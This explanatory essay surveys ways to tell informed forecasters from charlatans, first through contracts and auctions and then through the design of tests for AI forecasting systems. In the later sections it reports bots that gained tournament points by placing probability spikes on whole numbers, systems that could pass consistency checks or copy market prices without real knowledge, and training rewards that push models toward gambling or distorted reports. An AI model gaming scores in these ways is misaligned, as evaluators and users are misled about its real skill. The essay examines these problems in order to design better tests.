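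Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can avoid this problem. A charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold, before or after research. If charlatans would refuse a contract no matter what they believed, experts would expect a loss from it whatever their research showed, so they would refuse it too.

The right fee can still deter a charlatan who is able to learn a little. Suppose the charlatan can reduce their chance of paying by 0.05 at no cost, while the expert can reduce theirs by 0.125. At even odds, the charlatan would accept a fee of 9.6, but with a fee of 8.8 they expect to lose 0.2, while the expert still expects to gain 0.3.

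More seriously, the client has to know roughly how much the research costs and how much it helps. If the cost could be any amount, no single contract works, because some experts will find the research too expensive and be no different from charlatans. The contract also assumes that forecasters care only about their average payoff, but a cautious expert might refuse to risk a penalty of 200 for a fee of 76. And the client learns only which outcome the forecaster considers least likely, not how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

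### Letting experts bid

A client who doesn't know the experts' research costs can use an auction. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) assumes that several experts start with the same public forecast and can improve it at costs that only they know. The client announces how much each possible forecast would be worth. The experts then bid for a contract that pays the winner this value according to a proper scoring rule, minus the second-highest bid.

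In the pilot-study example, suppose a forecast is worth 10 to the client, minus 20 times the probability of its less likely outcome. A 50% forecast is then worth nothing, and the study raises the expected value to 2.5. The client offers the contract with a penalty of 20 and a fee of 10, and the experts in effect bid the fee down. An expert who can do the study for 1 bids a reduction of 1.5, and one who needs 2 bids a reduction of 0.5. The cheaper expert wins, but the fee falls only by the losing bid, to 9.5, so this expert expects to net 1. The client expects to gain 0.5, the same as if it had the more expensive expert on its staff.

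A charlatan with the public forecast of 50% can't gain from the contract, so he bids zero. But this result depends on everyone starting with the same forecast. A charlatan who was wrongly sure of one model would expect to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time, and so would bid 5 and win. The auction also hires only one expert, so it can't combine different people's information.

### Setting two experts against each other

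In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) use a second forecaster to penalize ignorance. Each forecaster receives the amount by which its Brier score beats the other's (negative if it does worse), plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster expects to do at least as well as the other, whatever the other reports, so it expects at least the bonus. An uninformed forecaster has to allow for a rival that knows the true probability. Against such a rival, it expects the bonus minus the squared distance between its own report and the true probability.

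Suppose an uninformed forecaster thinks the chance of rain could be either 25% or 75%. Its safest report is 50%, which is 0.25 away from both. On average, it then loses the square of that gap, 0.0625, to an informed rival. With a bonus of 0.05, its worst case is an expected loss of 0.0125. If it considers only the worst case, as Barreras and Riascos assume, it refuses the contract. The contract needs only one event, and the client always pays two bonuses in total because one forecaster gains whatever the other loses.

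The bonus in the published proof is too large. Barreras and Riascos set it at half the squared gap between two probabilities that the forecaster considers possible, or 0.125 here. A report halfway between them loses only a quarter of the squared gap, so an uninformed forecaster would still gain 0.0625 in the worst case. The argument works if the bonus is less than a quarter of the squared gap.

The client also has to know that gap. Barreras and Riascos suggest asking the forecasters which probabilities they consider possible, but an uninformed forecaster can exaggerate the range. If it says the chance could be 0% or 100%, the client might offer a bonus of up to 0.25, four times what the forecaster stands to lose.

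Barreras and Riascos extend the contract to forecasters who differ only in how much they know. If one can place the true probability within 5 percentage points and the other only within 15, their worst-case losses are 0.0025 and 0.0225. With a bonus of 0.01, only the better-informed forecaster accepts.

They describe the result as perfect screening, but it relies on uninformed forecasters being extremely cautious. Suppose an uninformed forecaster instead weighs the chances and expects an uninformed rival to say 50% as well. With a bonus of 0.05, it will accept unless it thinks the chance that its rival is informed is above 80%. A bonus of 0.01 lowers this threshold to 16%. But two informed forecasters facing each other earn only the bonus, so a very small one may not cover the cost of their research.

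Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that two uninformed forecasters who submit identical forecasts are certain to get the bonus. They don't need to coordinate if a public forecast is available. If both copy the same market price, neither can score worse than the other, and the client pays two bonuses for public information.

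## Designing forecasting tests for AI systems

Questions about the future take weeks or months to resolve, so researchers often test AI forecasters with backtests. A backtest asks about events after some past date and is meant to limit the system to information available at that date. It can cover thousands of questions in a day, but it also creates a new way to pass without skill, because later information can reach the system.

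### How the future leaks into a backtest

A test question can reveal its own answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

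Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and others had resolved early in this way. In a benchmark called PROPHET, at least 10% were trivial to answer for the same reason. If a system would otherwise have scored 0.20 on these questions, getting them exactly right improves its average Brier score by 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. For comparison, Alur and colleagues' system beat the market by 0.011 in its live test. Evaluators can fix this by keeping only questions whose answer could have been confirmed by now whether it was yes or no, but this leaves fewer questions.

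Questions that a language model writes from old news articles are worse. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often in detail that gives away the answer. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand unless they knew something. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from one news-based benchmark, without giving it any articles. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, where guessing gets 25%.

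Search is another source of leakage. Search engines can restrict results by date, but pages often change without getting a new date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, with results limited to January to September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search rankings can reflect what has happened since the pages were written. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, although the date had no special link to US elections until 2021.

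Paleka and colleagues give examples of this problem but no percentage. Alur and colleagues found leakage in 1.65% of their system's search results. The risk per forecast is higher because AI forecasters read many pages. If leaks were scattered at random, a forecast based on 50 results would have a 56% chance of including at least one. Filtering out pages that mention later events helps, but it can also remove pages whose original text would have misled a forecaster at the time. An archive of pages saved at the time is safer, provided its search program uses no information from later events.

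Training cutoffs are also unreliable. Developers publish the date when a model's training data supposedly end, mainly to warn users that its knowledge may be out of date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that there was no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. They give no percentage for this problem either.

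Leaving a gap between a model's training cutoff and the test questions reduces the risk that the model has already seen the answers. Li and colleagues excluded markets that resolved in the first half of 2025, but they chose that period to suit the earliest cutoff among their four Claude models, which was March 2025. The other three have cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, so some of the test questions may have resolved before those models' training data ended. This doesn't seem to have helped them much, since they scored between 0.186 and 0.192, slightly worse than the 0.183 of the model with the earliest cutoff.

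A model's release date is a safer boundary, but it leaves few resolved questions for testing a new model. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that leakage inflated any published result.

Live questions prevent all three kinds of leakage, but they take time. Metaculus opened the first question of its spring 2026 bot tournament on 7 January and published the analysis on 2 September.

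### Mistaken resolutions

Someone also has to decide how each question turned out. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI system with web search did this. The logarithmic score penalizes confident forecasters heavily for such mistakes. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and 2% of questions resolve the wrong way, a forecaster who never goes below 3.8% or above 96.2% will beat one who always reports the true probability. A cautious system may therefore lead a ranking partly because of the judges' errors. Metaculus checks for such errors by hand, and annulled 30 of its 327 spring questions.

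### Controlling access to public forecasts

A live test stops a system from looking up the outcome, but the system may still look up what other people expect. Leaving the market price out of the prompt prevents this only if the system can't search. Li and colleagues gave their models only the question, so a model could have copied a forecast only from its training data. But this test measures how well a model forecasts without reading the news, which is not how people would normally use one.

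A system with web access may still find the market price online when the prompt withholds it. Lee and colleagues withheld prices but allowed searches restricted by date. Averaged over their ten models, search improved skill relative to the market by 0.06 just after a market opened and by 1.18 just before it closed. Part of this difference arises because skill is calculated by dividing by the market's own Brier score, which tends to be smaller near the close. The rest could come from late news, prices quoted online or leaked outcomes. The models can't simply have been copying the current price, because all ten had a skill below −0.7 just before the close, and a perfect copier would have had zero.

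Evaluators can block prediction-market websites, but news articles often quote the odds. In the *Financial Times* test of interest rate forecasts, the AI system listed Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices as starting points, according to Good Judgment. Blocking every page that mentions odds would also remove a lot of useful news. Evaluators can instead record the pages the system reads and report separate results for questions where it saw a public forecast.

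Paleka and colleagues propose giving every forecaster the market price and scoring how much their forecasts improve on it, so that copying the price earns no credit. This test needs many questions because the improvements are small, and it can't show how a system performs where no market exists. The price also has to date from the moment when forecasts are due, or a system that finds a newer price will get credit for copying it.

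Trading with real money applies the same standard, since a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Like the gambler Skeptic, a trader betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money that much, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a bot can also profit from speed, by checking hundreds of markets for prices that don't yet reflect public news. The founder didn't expect to repeat the gain, because his AI had already taken the easy profits.

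Evaluators can also write new questions and close them before any public forecast exists. This leaves nothing to copy directly, although there may be a market on a related event. But evaluators have to write hundreds of questions and need another standard of comparison to replace the market price.

### How Metaculus compares bots with professionals

Metaculus uses professional forecasters as that standard. When its bot tournaments began in July 2024, each question stayed open for 24 hours. Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* explains that bots couldn't see the Community Prediction, the site's crowd forecast, while a question was open. By 2026, questions closed after 90 minutes. Some come from the main Metaculus site (Metaculus, 2026), so a bot with web access might still find a crowd forecast there. The rules forbid human help during forecasting. They also require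 bots to publish their reasoning and let staff inspect the code, which should make copying easier to notice.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period, without access to the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best scores on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

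The score for each question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative average means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
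| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The 2026 intervals rule out a professional lead as large as the one in the first half of 2025, but are compatible with a small lead for either side. The change between spring and summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

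Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help, because weaker bots make the median forecast worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about 50 questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026. With so few questions, the top rankings depend heavily on luck.

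In the tournaments, some bots also gained points without forecasting any better. Certain questions require a probability distribution over a number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. The answer has to be a whole number, but the scoring sometimes treated it as continuous. These bots put all their probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raised their scores. People had to draw their distributions on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. When Metaculus notices this, it converts the question to a format that allows only whole numbers.

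### Checks that need no outcomes

Some checks give results immediately, even for questions that won't resolve for decades. An evaluator can ask several related questions and see whether the answers obey the laws of probability. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2035. The chance of a stock market crash must equal the average of its chances under each possible election winner, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning.

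Inconsistent answers contain avoidable error. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the average Brier score on the two questions by 0.0025, whether or not the event happens.

But a system can make that correction, and pass the checks, without knowing anything about the event. It can treat every basic event as a fair coin toss and calculate everything else from that. It can also invent one complete future and answer 100% or 0% to every question to match it. This is an extreme form of betting on one election result, and the answers are perfectly consistent. Copying prices from a market where traders have already removed the inconsistencies also works. Consistency checks can therefore expose a careless forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is informed.

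Agreement between forecasters has the same weakness. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring only if the three relied on different evidence, and two systems that search the same web may well not have done so.

### Asking about events that never happened

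Olszewski and Sandroni's non-manipulable test requires a complete theory, meaning a forecast for every possible record of past events. A person can't supply this, but an evaluator can give a fixed AI model any invented record and ask for the next forecast. The idea that such a model could take this kind of test is an inference from the theory; those papers don't discuss it.

In practice, the model's version, instructions and search results must all stay fixed, and the model must not recognise the invented record as false. Twenty yes/no events allow about a million possible records, but the evaluator need only ask about the ones the test uses. The theoretical limits on such tests still apply.

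Invented records may be more useful for detecting particular strategies, though this too is an inference. An evaluator could change the market price in the prompt from 70% to 30% and leave everything else the same. A copier's forecast would move by the full 40 points, while a forecaster with strong evidence of its own would move less. Changing a model's record of past errors on unrelated questions should not change its forecast unless the model is using that record to correct its calibration.

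Games let testers check forecasts about alternative histories against actual outcomes. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a tester can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Replaying one position 400 times would usually give the true probability of an event to within five percentage points, so the tester could check a single forecast. Forecasters also have no market price to copy. But skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to the real world. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than at ordinary ones.

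### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts sometimes affect the events they predict, though everything so far assumes they don't. For example, the forecasting site Manifold suggests that users bet on achieving their own goals to motivate themselves.

When a forecast affects the event, a proper scoring rule may no longer reward honesty. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 10% if the published forecast is zero, and rises by 0.8 percentage points for each point in the forecast. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting chance of failure, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasts of 0% and 100% make the chance of failure 10% and 90%, and both have an expected score of 0.10. The forecaster therefore scores best by making failure either very unlikely or very likely, with no penalty for choosing the latter.

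An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the forecasts secret until the questions resolve. The test then measures the forecaster's accuracy when nobody reacts to its forecasts, which may differ from its accuracy once people start using them.

### Training on forecasting scores

Training a model directly on resolved questions creates more opportunities for false skill. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that has learned who won an election can easily answer a question later in training about who won the primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but each question then comes soon after the events the model has just learned about, so the model practises only short-range forecasting.

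There is little direct evidence on whether such training teaches models to gamble. A proper score gives a model no reason to gamble if it is trained on many independent questions. But questions from a single year are not independent, because they depend on the same election result and the same wars. A model can improve its training score by learning to assume that these events would turn out as they did, and it may be just as confident on later questions about events that are still uncertain.

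Giving a model the market price during training creates an incentive to stay close to it, because the price is hard to beat. Subtracting the market's score from the reward doesn't change this incentive. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by comparing its forecasts with the Community Prediction. The new prompt did better by that measure, but in the live tournament in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original. The difference may be due to chance, and the test changed only the prompt, not the model.

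Developers could instead reward a model for improving a combined forecast, but its own forecasts would then be harder to use. Suppose the reward is based on the Brier score of a plain average of the model's forecast and the market price. If the price is 80% and the model's best estimate is 90%, the model does best by reporting 100%, because that brings the average to 90%. Anyone who read the model's forecast on its own would think the event was certain.
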